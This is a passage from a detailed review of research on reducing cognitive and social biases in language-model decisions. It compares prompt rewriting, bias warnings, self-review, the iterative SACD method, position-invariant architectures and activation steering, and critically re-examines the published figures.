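The examples often made the models' decisions worse. Given the contrastive example, Llama 2 13B admitted 43.2% of applicants under the "admit" question and all of them under the "reject" question. Llama 2 7B admitted at least 99.6% under both questions with that example, but with the counterfactual pair it admitted 54.2% under one and nobody under the other. In the maths test, GPT-3.5 judged hardly anyone to be good at maths after seeing either kind of example. It wasn't just copying the answers marked as right in the examples, because those were "yes". The researchers blame the amount of text the examples add and the difficulty of finding a short case that explains the mistake.

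The starred gaps in the table are therefore not evidence of fair treatment. The table leaves out the untreated Llama 2 7B because it has the same problem in the framing test. The model admitted 0.2% of applicants under one framing of the question and none under the other. Self-help raised these rates to 46.2% and 39.5%. This widened the gap from 0.2 to 6.7 points, but the model began to distinguish between applicants.

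GPT-3.5's gender gap rose from 8.5 to 15.0 points with self-help. The gap may not have shrunk because GPT-3.5's rewriting reduced the share of prompts that mentioned gender by only 8.9%. The increase could be due to chance. GPT-4 removed gender from every prompt, and its rates for women and men still differed by two points, so small differences in rewriting and random variation can produce a gap of that size even when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

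The Llama models did worst at reviewing their earlier decisions. The 13B version changed 52.1% of its decisions when it saw the whole list, and the 7B version changed 39.9%, compared with 17.5% for GPT-4 and 5.2% for GPT-3.5. A few changes are to be expected if the original order distorted some decisions, but when a model reverses half of them, there's little reason to trust either the original decisions or the revised ones. The researchers conclude that only more capable models should do this kind of review.

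Their general summary of the table, that the models "mostly improve" on the untreated prompts, is more favourable than the numbers. The full results cover four models, four remedies and three tests (framing, gender and anchoring), which makes 48 comparisons. By the researchers' own measures, the score improved in 22, got worse in 24 and stayed the same in two. Four of the improvements came from models that gave nearly everyone the same answer.

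This count somewhat understates how well the remedies work, because several models already had almost no gap and could hardly improve. Self-help does look better where the gap was substantial, reducing four of the five such gaps in the table. The evidence supports preferring self-help to the other three remedies on these models, but not a general claim that prompt remedies help.

The researchers also report that more capable models are better at removing biased content. Their results support this for gender, which GPT-4 removed completely and the Llama models did not, but not for framing. The loaded wording remained in 2.7% of the prompts rewritten by GPT-4 and 17.2% of those rewritten by GPT-3.5, compared with 1.4% for Llama 2 7B and none for Llama 2 13B.

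Echterhoff and colleagues tested one bias at a time and suggest repeating self-help to remove several biases. Self-adaptive cognitive debiasing (SACD) is a related approach that finds, classifies and rewrites biased sentences in repeated rounds.

### Warnings that name the bias

BiasBuster's warning may have been too vague. Sumita and colleagues tested a more specific warning, AwaRe, which they adapted from research on crowd workers. For order bias it reads: "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." They compared it with SoPro ("social projection"), an instruction to answer as most people would.

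GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged other models' writing by picking the better of two answers. The answers came from an existing test set of 50 questions, each answered by 16 models. Judging every pair twice gave 12,000 judgments per bias. In the test for the bandwagon effect, the prompt claimed first that most people preferred one answer, and then that they preferred the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge followed the supposed majority both times.

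AwaRe lowered that share from 52.4% to 26.0% in GPT-3.5 and from 21.4% to 14.2% in GPT-4. SoPro raised it to 95.5% in GPT-3.5. The increase is unsurprising and arguably isn't a bias, because if the prompt asks for the majority's answer and also gives the majority's opinion, a model that repeats that opinion is following the instruction.

AwaRe barely changed order bias. The share of GPT-3.5's judgments that depended on the order went from 24.2% to 23.6%, and GPT-4's from 15.2% to 15.3%. Sumita and colleagues report no significant change in their results, but in their discussion they list order bias among the biases that AwaRe reduced in GPT-3.5. The warning also did not reduce GPT-3.5's preference for longer answers, although it nearly removed GPT-4's much weaker preference.

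One possible explanation is that a model can disregard a sentence about what most people think, but has no such sentence to skip when the bias comes from the order of two answers. But the pattern does not hold everywhere. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that prompt instructions strongly reduced the tendency to choose the first option in opinion surveys, while making biases of judgment slightly worse.

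Even where AwaRe works, someone has to know which bias to name, a limit that Sumita and colleagues acknowledge. An office could list every bias it can think of, but they didn't test that kind of prompt.

### Warnings and rewriting on newer models

Xu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on BiasBuster, retested BiasBuster's warning and self-help methods on seven newer models, but measured social rather than cognitive bias. In one of their questions, two people are in an office, one who jogs after work and one who uses a wheelchair, and the model must choose which of them is productive. Nothing in the text supports either choice. The score is the share of answers that don't pick the person favoured by the stereotype.

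On short questions like this one, self-help raised GPT-4o mini's score from 46.9% to 92.2%, while the warning raised it only to 56.5%. In five-turn dialogues, the warning worked better, raising the score from 66.3% to 93.6%, compared with 71.7% for self-help. Xu and colleagues explain that longer texts are harder to rewrite coherently. In 3.8% of cases, the rewriting changed the meaning of the request, so the response no longer fitted the original.

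Part of the gain on short questions may come from letting the model decline to choose, rather than from removing bias. The original prompt presents two people and requires the model to choose between them. If a rewritten prompt drops this requirement, the model can reply that it cannot tell, which counts as an unbiased answer. That reply would be right here, but an admissions officer who needs a decision cannot always accept it.

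*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of warnings against cognitive bias. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B as judges and tested each for seven biases, usually on 500 pairs of answers per bias. A warning that named and described the bias in question raised 13 of the 21 scores, lowered seven and left one unchanged.

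The largest gains were for authority bias, the tendency to trust an answer because it cites experts. To test for it, the researchers added invented citations to the incorrect answers. The warning raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. For the other six biases, ten scores rose and seven fell, mostly by a few points or less. The abstract's phrase "consistent improvements" is accurate for authority bias but not for all seven biases.

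The gains on authority bias should also be interpreted cautiously, because only the wrong answers carried citations. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore shows that a warning can make a model discount a cue, but not that the model would still give weight to a cue that is good evidence, such as a distinguished referee's opinion.

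Kapetanovic and colleagues studied a form of anchoring that could easily arise in an office. Eight models scored texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note with a score supposedly from an earlier round, which was actually a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included the note.

The researchers then took one text and told GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores and other information about earlier rounds. This warning raised the average score both with and without the note, so it did not narrow the gap between the two conditions. Without the warning, the average was 4.25 for prompts without the note and 3.82 for prompts with it, a gap of 0.43 points. With the warning, the averages were 4.50 and 4.04, a gap of 0.46 points. An office that tested the warning only on prompts with the note would have wrongly concluded that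 it removed about half of the note's effect.

A second experiment had a better result. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories by whether they complied with the rules. Without the warning, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong label from an earlier check. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there. The warning seems to have lowered accuracy by about two points when there was no wrong label, but it removed the measured loss from the wrong label. The margin of error is about five points either way, so a small effect of the label may remain.

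The same model responded very differently to the same warning in two tasks. The tasks differed in both material (a single text or hundreds of real messages) and answer format (a numerical score or a choice of category), so it isn't clear which difference matters. Kapetanovic and colleagues decline to recommend any of their prompts for general use. They also cite earlier work by Lou and Sun, in which instructions to ignore an anchor did not fully remove its effect on GPT-4 and Gemini.

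Kraishan asked models to restate the anchor before answering. This reduced the models' average anchoring in all five cases, although it increased anchoring in DeepSeek-V3. Because there were so few cases, Kraishan presents the method only as something easy to try that is worth testing.

General appeals to fairness have done little to reduce bias in somewhat older models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) examines models' tendency to favour themselves and their makers. In its follow-up tests from January 2026, telling GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to be "neutral and unbiased" had very limited effect. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), Zuo, Wan and Wang simulated patients who insisted on a wrong diagnosis. Telling the models to watch for the patient's bias brought only limited and inconsistent improvements.

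### Asking for a second look

A user can also ask the model to check its answer for bias after it has given one. This can make the answer worse, as the Llama 2 results showed, and some newer small models have the same problem. In *Self-Debias* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 9.5 points across a set of tests when the prompt asked it to correct itself.

*Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes asking a model that question after any answer, and reports that models then describe possible errors, biases and contrary evidence missing from their first reply. A good list of objections could help a loan officer who reads it, but it doesn't prove that the model's next decision will be better. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) argues that awareness of bias is not enough, and turns methods psychologists use against prejudice into step-by-step procedures for the model to follow. The procedures reduced social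 bias even on tests and types of bias that the examples given to the model had not covered.

Yin and colleagues obtained the best results for review. Their judges analysed their own decision for a named bias and then decided again, which improved 20 of the 21 scores. For example, Gemma's accuracy when the wrong answer was longer rose from 76.4% to 91.6%, whereas the warning had slightly lowered it. Claude did almost as well on most of the biases when the instruction mentioned only "any systematic bias", so users may not need to guess the bias in advance. Claude was also no more lenient towards its own judgments, since describing the first decision as another model's changed the scores by less than one point.

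Authority bias was the only bias for which the warning worked better than the review. Claude had initially judged 106 pairs wrongly. The warning corrected 62 of these errors and the review 28. In a typical failure of the review, Claude recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its choice had been unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Yin and colleagues suggest that the warning worked better because it came before Claude had formed a judgment. They recommend warnings for biases that a user can foresee from the task's format and reviews for those that depend on the content, but they did not test the two together.

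## Prompts that contain several biases at once

A loan file can contain several things that might distort a decision, such as a colleague's opinion, a warning about the cost of mistakes and a remark about recent refusals. Self-help rewrites the text once, whether the file contains several of these or none. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* that a single pass often leaves some of the biasing content in place. Their alternative, self-adaptive cognitive debiasing (SACD), keeps checking and rewriting until the model finds nothing more to remove.

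In one of their examples, the model had to classify a statement about trade deficits as describing an "expansionary" or a "contractionary" phenomenon, and the right answer was "contractionary". The prompt also included claims that 70% of the questions had the answer "expansionary", that only a wrong answer of "contractionary" would be severely punished, and that most people favoured "expansionary". Self-help deleted the percentages and reduced the threat to the phrase "without fear of punishment", but it kept the sentence about what most people favoured, and the model answered wrongly. SACD removed all three cues, and the model answered correctly.

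### How SACD works

Each round has three steps, and each step is a separate request to the same model. If x is the current prompt, the steps are:

S = Determination(x)

a = Analysis(x, S)

x′ = Debiasing(x, a)

In the determination step, the model splits the prompt into sentences and marks each one as biased or not, producing a list S of sentences with their marks. If it marks none as biased, the loop ends and the model answers the prompt. Otherwise, in the analysis step, the model writes an explanation, a, of which biases the marked sentences contain. In the debiasing step, it uses that explanation to rewrite the prompt "while retaining the normal task". The new prompt x′ replaces x, and the next round begins.

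The table follows an invented loan prompt through two rounds.

| Original prompt | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "approve" or "refuse". | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The applicant runs a bakery and wants $20,000 for a new oven. | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The bakery has made a profit for four years, and she repaid an earlier loan on time. | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| In this batch, 70% of the files have the answer "refuse". | Deleted | |
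| A wrong approval will bring severe punishment, and a wrong refusal will bring none. | Decide without fear of punishment. | Deleted |
| Most officers think the answer is "refuse". | Unchanged | Deleted |

In round one, the model marks the sentences about the batch and the punishment but misses the one about the other officers. It then names the biases and rewrites the prompt, for a total of three calls. Round two takes three more calls, in which the model marks and removes the other officers' opinion and a leftover phrase about punishment. In the seventh call, the model finds nothing left to mark, and in the eighth it makes the decision.

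Rewriting a prompt r times takes 3r + 2 calls. A file in which the model finds no bias takes two calls, the same as self-help, while a direct answer takes one. A bank with 1,000 files that each needed two rounds of rewriting would make 8,000 calls. The calls for one file must run one after another because each depends on the result of the last.

Long files add to the amount of text the model must write. If it copies out every sentence when it marks them, two rounds of rewriting produce five copies of the file, three from the determination steps and two from the rewriting. For a file of 2,000 words, that is about 10,000 words of output before the decision. The model may also drop or alter a fact each time it rewrites the file.

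### Three cues that point to the wrong answer

Lyu and colleagues tested SACD on three sets of questions with known answers. In the finance set, the model must decide whether each sentence from meetings of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee points towards tighter or looser monetary policy. The medical set contains yes-or-no research questions based on abstracts of biomedical papers. The researchers removed questions whose correct answer was "maybe". The legal set contains yes-or-no questions about international citizenship and licence grants.

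They then added cues to each prompt. For availability bias, they stated that the answer was the wrong option in 70% of the questions and the right option in 30%. For the bandwagon effect, they stated that most people preferred the wrong option. For loss aversion, the tendency to avoid losses more strongly than one seeks equal gains, they threatened severe punishment if the model chose the right option and it turned out to be wrong, but no punishment for the other option. Each question appeared with one cue in each of the three single-bias conditions and with all three cues in the multi-bias condition.

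GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1 answered 500 questions per condition, and GPT-4o answered 100. The researchers set the models to minimise random variation. They compared SACD with no treatment and seven other methods. Three of these were self-help, BiasBuster's general warning about cognitive bias, and examples of biased and unbiased answers. The other four were general techniques for improving answers: ordinary worked examples, chain-of-thought prompting, a debate between three copies of the model, and Reflexion, in which the model writes feedback on its own answer and tries again.

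The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained all three cues.

| Task and model | No remedy | Awareness prompt | Self-help | SACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 45.6 | 84.8 |
| Finance, GPT-4o | 19.0 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| Finance, Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 | 83.8 | 77.4 | 89.8 |
| Finance, Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 71.2 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Medical, GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 51.6 | 71.2 |
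| Medical, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 88.0 |
| Medical, Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8 | 30.2 | 82.6 | 88.4 |
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 92.2 |
| Legal, GPT-3.5 | 21.8 | 14.4 | 12.4 | 78.4 |
| Legal, GPT-4o | 9.0 | 33.0 | 85.0 | 94.0 |
| Legal, Llama 3.1 70B | 2.0 | 20.8 | 84.0 | 88.6 |
| Legal, Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 50.0 | 72.4 | 89.6 |

Random guessing would score about 50% on these two-option questions, so a score near zero means the model almost always chose the option the cues favoured. GPT-4o got every medical question wrong without debiasing. It also did much worse than the small Llama model on the finance questions, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to mislead.

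SACD had the highest score in all 12 rows. Its lead over self-help was 8 to 11 points for GPT-4o. Each score is based on only 100 questions, so each of these differences alone is only slightly larger than chance would plausibly produce, but SACD was ahead on all three tasks. The lead was far larger for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy on the legal questions was lower with self-help than with no treatment.

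GPT-4o did almost equally well with either method when the prompt contained only one cue. SACD was never more than two points ahead, and the scores were identical in four of the nine comparisons. The extra calls therefore improved the scores very little for a capable model and a single obvious cue.

A perfect method would turn all four versions of a question into the same clean prompt, so the scores would be the same whichever cues were in the original. In practice, the scores often differed. Llama 3.1 8B with SACD got 92.2% of the medical questions right when the prompt contained all three cues, but only 60.2% when it contained the availability cue alone. The model may have missed that cue more often when it appeared alone, or it may have changed the question while rewriting it.

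### When more discussion made things worse

Debate reduced average accuracy in nine of the 12 combinations of task and model. It was particularly harmful with the bandwagon cue, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87% to 72% on the finance questions, 63% to 33% on the medical ones and 85% to 55% on the legal ones. Lyu and colleagues attribute such losses to biased feedback between the copies. All three copies read the same claim about the majority, and any copy that accepts it adds to the majority the others see.

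Reflexion also lowered GPT-3.5's average on all three tasks, though it raised GPT-4o's on each of them.

Chain-of-thought prompting did better, raising the average in eight combinations, lowering it in three and leaving one unchanged. But with the loss-aversion cue alone, it cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the medical questions from 66.4% to 3.0%. With all three cues, it raised the model's accuracy from 5.8% to 50.0%. A model that writes out its reasoning may notice that a cue is irrelevant, but it may also build an argument on it.

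### Which steps matter

To find out which steps of SACD caused the improvement, the researchers removed some of them and retested GPT-3.5. The table gives its accuracy on prompts with all three cues.

| Version | Finance | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SACD | 84.8 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| Without analysis | 69.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |
| Without determination, one round only | 64.8 | 35.0 | 43.2 |
| Without either, one round only | 45.6 | 51.6 | 12.4 |

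The version of SACD without analysis marks sentences and rewrites repeatedly but doesn't name the biases. It kept most of SACD's advantage over a single plain rewrite, and almost all of it on the medical questions. Naming the biases helped substantially on the other two tasks, but on the medical questions, naming them and rewriting once did worse than rewriting once without naming them.

Removing the determination step also removes the loop, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit comes from marking sentences or from repetition. Testing self-help repeated two or three times would help to separate the two, and would use less compute than SACD. Naming the bias may also matter less for newer models. It mattered less when Claude reviewed its own judgments in the tests by Yin and colleagues, but SACD rewrites the prompt instead of reviewing an answer, so that result may not apply.

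Most of the gain came in the first round, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 26.9 points on finance, 43.9 on medicine and 26.1 on law across the four conditions. The second and third rounds together added 9.0, 6.8 and 2.7 points. These averages probably understate the value of later rounds for prompts with several cues, since three of the four conditions had only one cue. An office could reasonably limit the method to two or three rounds, which would also prevent the model from rewriting a file indefinitely.

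### When deleting the cue would be a mistake

Every cue in these tests was false and pointed to the wrong answer, so deleting it could only help. A simple program that deleted any sentence containing "most people", "punishment" or "70%" would have removed the cues without a language model. The results show that SACD can find and remove misleading sentences of these kinds, but not that it can tell misleading sentences from useful ones, which is harder and matters more for real files.

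The availability cue, for example, gives a base rate. If the figure were reliable, a model that assigned an answer a probability of only 60% should change its answer if told that this answer is correct for just 30% of questions. Some of the errors Lyu and colleagues recorded may therefore be sensible responses to false information.

The loss-aversion cue is even harder to call a bias. A person who faces severe punishment for one kind of mistake and none for the other has a good reason to avoid the first kind, even if they weigh losses and gains equally. For example, if a bank earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $10,000 when the borrower defaults, it should approve the loan only if the chance of default is below about 9%. An applicant with a 15% chance of default will probably repay, but the bank should still refuse. If SACD deleted the sentence giving these amounts, the model might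 approve the loan because repayment was more likely than default. Likewise, a doctor needs to know that missing a blood clot is far more harmful than ordering an unnecessary scan.

A model can also make this kind of mistake without deleting anything. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, instructions to avoid bias raised average accuracy on framing questions from 17.7% to 24.3%. But the instructions lowered it from 42.8% to 21.8% on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Accuracy also fell by about 17 points on questions about mental accounting, the tendency to treat money differently according to where it came from or what it is for. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instructions may interfere with valid rules of thumb in financial reasoning.

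Removing only some of the biasing cues can also make a decision more biased. All three cues in the multi-bias prompts favoured the same wrong answer, so removing any of them moved the model in the right direction. In a real loan file, however, an enthusiastic note from the branch manager might push the model towards approval while an irrelevant remark about another customer's default pushes it towards refusal. If the two roughly cancel out and the model removes only the remark, its decision will be biased towards approval.

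### Prompts with nothing to remove

Lyu and colleagues' main results cover only prompts with added bias cues. Without scores for the original questions, the results don't show how fully SACD reversed the cues' effects or whether it worsens answers to unbiased prompts.

An earlier draft, in which the method has the name "self-debiasing", gives some indication. It refers to a no-bias condition and reports that GPT-3.5's average accuracy on the finance questions rose from 58.9% to 84.8%. The later paper gives scores for the other four conditions. If the draft's averages give equal weight to all five conditions and the other scores did not change, the missing score without treatment is:

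5 × 58.9 − (69.2 + 46.8 + 79.8 + 1.6) = 97.1

The same calculation gives 83.0% with the method, a loss of about 14 points on clean prompts. For the medical questions, the estimates are 93.6% without the method and 76.8% with it, and for the legal questions they are 94.3% and 80.8%. These are reconstructions rather than published scores, but the estimated loss is substantial in all three cases.

If they are right, an office using GPT-3.5 would have to consider how often its prompts contain a misleading cue. On the finance questions, SACD improved accuracy by about 20 points on average when there was one cue. Its gains would therefore outweigh its losses only if more than roughly two in five prompts contained such a cue. SACD might reduce accuracy less on clean prompts with a more capable model, but the published results for GPT-4o don't include that comparison.

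False alarms in the determination step could cause such losses. Yang, Zhan and colleagues found in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model* that Llama 2 7B recognised biased content well but also classified more than 90% of unbiased content as biased. They tested social bias on an old, small model, and newer models are probably better. But even a low rate of false alarms is a problem in a long file. If a model wrongly marks 1% of harmless sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 33% chance of marking at least one in a file of 40 harmless sentences. At 5%, the chance is 87%. SACD then asks the model to explain the bias in the marked sentence and rewrite the prompt, but it has no step for checking the new version against the original facts.

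*Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making*, the latest version of the paper (November 2025), reports in its abstract that SACD had the lowest average "bias scores", whereas the earlier abstract reports the highest average accuracy. Both abstracts mention only prompts with one or several biases, not prompts with none. The comparison with unbiased prompts matters more when the measure is a bias score, because a method can lower that score by deleting useful evidence along with the cue.

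There appears to be no independent test of SACD on newer models or on real files. The closest comparison is *Fin-Bias* (2026), which tests a different method on 8,868 long reports by financial analysts. The researchers gave models each report with the analyst's investment rating, without it, or with a fake rating, and the models tended to follow whatever rating they saw. The paper's method detects human opinions in the text and encourages the model to judge independently. With this method, some models predicted stock returns better than the analysts did.

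Unlike the cues that Lyu and colleagues invented, an analyst's rating may be informative, and researchers can use later returns to check whether a model was right to depart from it. A hospital can't use this result to decide whether to hide a specialist's opinion from a model, because specialists may be better at diagnosis than analysts are at predicting share prices. It could run the same kind of test on past cases with known outcomes, comparing the model's accuracy with and without the specialist's opinion.

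## Changing the model: activation steering and training

Advocates of changing the model argue that rewording prompts can only mask a bias with deeper causes. Song and colleagues name three such causes: the training text, the way the network processes text in order, and later training on human preferences. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others, and knowing the cause of a bias is not enough to remove it.

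### Training text and human preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples. In instruction tuning, these examples pair requests with good answers. Many developers also use human raters' preferences to adjust which answers the model gives.

Pretraining is a plausible source of bias because people's writing reflects their errors of judgment. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by tuning two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own instruction data and each other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 biases, 30 of them with Malberg and colleagues' tests. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction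 data. The random seed made only a small difference.

This result concerns the pretrained model as a whole and does not isolate the effect of the training text. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and network design, either of which could affect their biases. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are much more alike, so network design is probably not the whole explanation.

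Instruction tuning still changed individual biases substantially. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. For logically valid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After instruction tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a "latent" bias which tuning then brings out, but they infer this bias rather than measure it directly. A developer who changes the instruction data may therefore change a particular bias substantially without changing the model's overall pattern of biases.

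The evidence about human preferences is weaker. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B chose the first option in opinion surveys 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. They attribute this to training on human feedback, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that the tendency might come from next-word prediction.

Comparing a model before and after its later training is more informative. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* does this for two small models, measuring how far an anchor moved the average answer as a percentage of the range of options. In Qwen2.5 7B, later training increased the effect of high anchors from 13% to 20% and that of low anchors from 11% to 14%. In Llama 3.1 8B, it increased the effect of low anchors from 3.5% to 6.3% but reduced that of high anchors from 4.2% to 2.3%. Later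 training can therefore strengthen or weaken anchoring, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of training on human preferences.

### Does reading in order make bias unavoidable?

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. They divide the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers using information from other tokens. Most models use causal masking, which limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. In a list of four applicants, a to d, the representation of applicant d can therefore draw on the text about applicant a, but not the other way round.

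*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calculates what this does before any training. Suppose every token draws equally on all the tokens it can see. With one layer, every part of the prompt has the same influence on the last token. With more layers, early text gains influence because it also reaches the last token indirectly, through all the tokens in between. If x is a position in the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and H is the number of layers, the influence of the text at x is:

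ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

According to this formula, the first tenth of the prompt has 10% of the influence in a network with one layer, 33% with two layers and 60% with three.

Causal masking creates a tendency towards primacy bias, but other parts of a real network can weaken or reverse it. The formula leaves out residual connections, which carry each token's own numbers directly from one layer to the next. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that causal masking moves influence towards the start of the text while stronger residual connections move it towards the end. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that common methods of encoding the distance between tokens also partly offset the effect of masking.

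The prompt also affects how strong the bias is. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports tests of Google's Gemma 4 under ten prompt conditions. The model generally favoured earlier positions, but the effect was about five times as large in one condition as in another. The network was the same in every condition, so its design cannot explain the difference.

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) make the much stronger claim that primacy bias, anchoring and order effects are mathematically unavoidable in any model with causal masking, but their theorems prove considerably less.

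The argument for primacy bias adds up the attention each position receives. With four tokens in one layer, each spreading its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it, the totals are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. The first token receives the most because all four attend to it. To extend this to other patterns of attention, the proof compares an earlier position with a later one and cancels the attention each receives from the tokens after both. This step is valid only if the two amounts are equal, but they can differ.

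The step from attention to answers has a different problem. Wu and colleagues assume that a model's output depends on position, and their conclusion that reversing some input must change the output does little more than restate this assumption. It would also hold for any model that understands language, since "the bank sued the borrower" and "the borrower sued the bank" contain the same words but mean different things. The theorem does not imply that reordering four applicants must change who gets the place, or that the first applicant must benefit.

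Wu and colleagues argue that, for anchoring, some information about the anchor must reach the answer, and they estimate a minimum of 3.2 nats (a unit of information) in a typical model. An answer with n possible values can carry at most ln n nats. A yes-or-no decision can therefore carry no more than 0.69 nats and a choice among eleven options no more than 2.40, so the estimate cannot be right for decisions like these. Wu and colleagues describe it as a rough guide to the order of magnitude. Information that reaches the answer also need not pull it noticeably towards the anchor, as gpt-oss-120b's near-zero index for random anchors in Jhang's tests illustrates.

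The last theorem concerns how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging a model's answers over every possible order. Four applicants require 24 runs, and ten require more than 3.6 million. But Wu and colleagues also show that a random sample of orders gives a good approximation. By their formula, the typical error with 100 random orders is at most five percentage points.

Their experiments do show that position matters. They tested an anchor at eight positions in a short text, and its effect generally declined as it came later, across 12 models from the GPT-4 generation and earlier. This doesn't show that every model with causal masking must behave the same way.

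*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes order effects by changing how existing models process a set of documents. The modified model keeps causal masking within each document but lets every document draw on all the others. It also replaces the documents' original positions with new ones based on each document's relevance to the text being processed. Wang and colleagues prove that reordering the documents cannot change the model's output. The method needs no retraining and far fewer calculations than averaging over every order. It raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points when models judged pairs of reasoning answers.

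*Set-LLM* (2025) describes a redesigned network with the same guarantee. The network needs extra training but runs as fast as an ordinary model, and it did at least as well as the original models when the options came in random order.

Both methods remove causal masking between the items, and Wu and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't apply without it. Anyone who can alter the network can therefore remove order bias between applicants with reasonable trade-offs. The guarantee doesn't extend to anchoring or framing, because an irrelevant number or a loaded verb stays in the prompt whatever the order of the applicants.

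### Looking for bias inside the model

When removing order bias, engineers can specify exactly what the network should ignore. No such simple rule exists for anchoring or framing, so Huang and colleagues looked for signs of bias in the model's internal activations. Their benchmark, CogBias, covers four families of bias: judgment biases, such as anchoring and status quo bias; information-processing biases, such as preferring whichever of two answers comes first; social biases, which are stereotypes; and response biases, which are habits in answering surveys, such as choosing the first option.

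Huang and colleagues first tried prompts, and the results differed greatly between families of bias. Debiasing instructions raised position independence, the measure for response biases, by 40.5 percentage points. They raised accuracy on social biases by 5.9 points, made almost no difference to information-processing biases and lowered accuracy on judgment biases by 4.4 points. The researchers conclude that response and social biases are relatively shallow, while judgment and information-processing biases are deeper and need a stronger intervention.

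The 40.5-point gain may overstate the instruction's effect. In the published example, the debiasing prompt states that the options are in random order and also shuffles them. If a model chooses an answer for its content and that answer is listed first, shuffling alone will make its choices look less dependent on position. The measure also gives a perfect score to a model that chooses the first option half the time, although random choice would select it only 36.8% of the time.

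Huang and colleagues then trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number from one layer of the network by a weight and uses the total to sort prompts into two groups. If it sorts new prompts correctly, the layer contains information about the difference between the groups.

The first probes were more than 99% accurate, but they had merely learned to detect an instruction to think carefully. Only the unbiased prompts began with this instruction. The probes succeeded even at the earliest layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the meaning of the text.

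The researchers therefore wrote pairs of instructions with the same structure and length. For judgment biases, they wrote in one version that earlier examples "often provide reliable indicators of future performance", and in the other that earlier examples do not reliably predict future performance. The new probes were still 97.8% accurate on average. A probe trained on one model did no better than chance on the other, so whatever the probes detected, the two models represented it differently.

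This is a better test, but it still does not show that the probes found a bias. Both instructions mention the same shortcut, but one recommends it and the other warns against it. The researchers labelled each example by its prompt rather than by the model's answer, so a probe could learn to tell a recommendation from a warning without detecting whether the answer would be biased.

### Steering away from bias

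Activation steering changes the internal numbers while the model is running. Huang and colleagues calculated the average numbers at one layer for the prompts that encouraged a bias, and subtracted the average for the prompts that discouraged it. The result, called the mean-difference direction, was scaled to a length of 1 to give v. When the model processed a new prompt, they changed its numbers h at that layer to:

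h′ = h − αv

The strength α determines how far the numbers move. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (6, 5) for the prompts that encouraged bias and (3, 1) for the others. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). If a new prompt produces (7, 4) and α is 2, steering changes the numbers to (7 − 1.2, 4 − 1.6), or (5.8, 2.4). The later layers then use the new values. Steering subtracts the same amount for every prompt, even if it contains nothing biasing.

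At the settings the researchers selected, steering lowered the bias score (the share of answers they classed as biased) by 26% to 32%. The reductions were similar for all four families of bias, including the judgment biases that prompts had made worse. According to the abstract, steering caused "negligible degradation" in Llama's other abilities on 25 tests, while Qwen lost up to 19 points.

However, the researchers tested the models' other abilities at different strengths from those that produced the main reductions in bias. The table gives both strengths (α) and the average change, in points, on the tests of other abilities.

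| Bias family | Llama: α for bias | Llama: α for abilities | Llama: change | Qwen: α for bias | Qwen: α for abilities | Qwen: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 2.6 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | −19.0 |
| Information processing | 3.0 | 0.1 | +0.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 | −10.8 |
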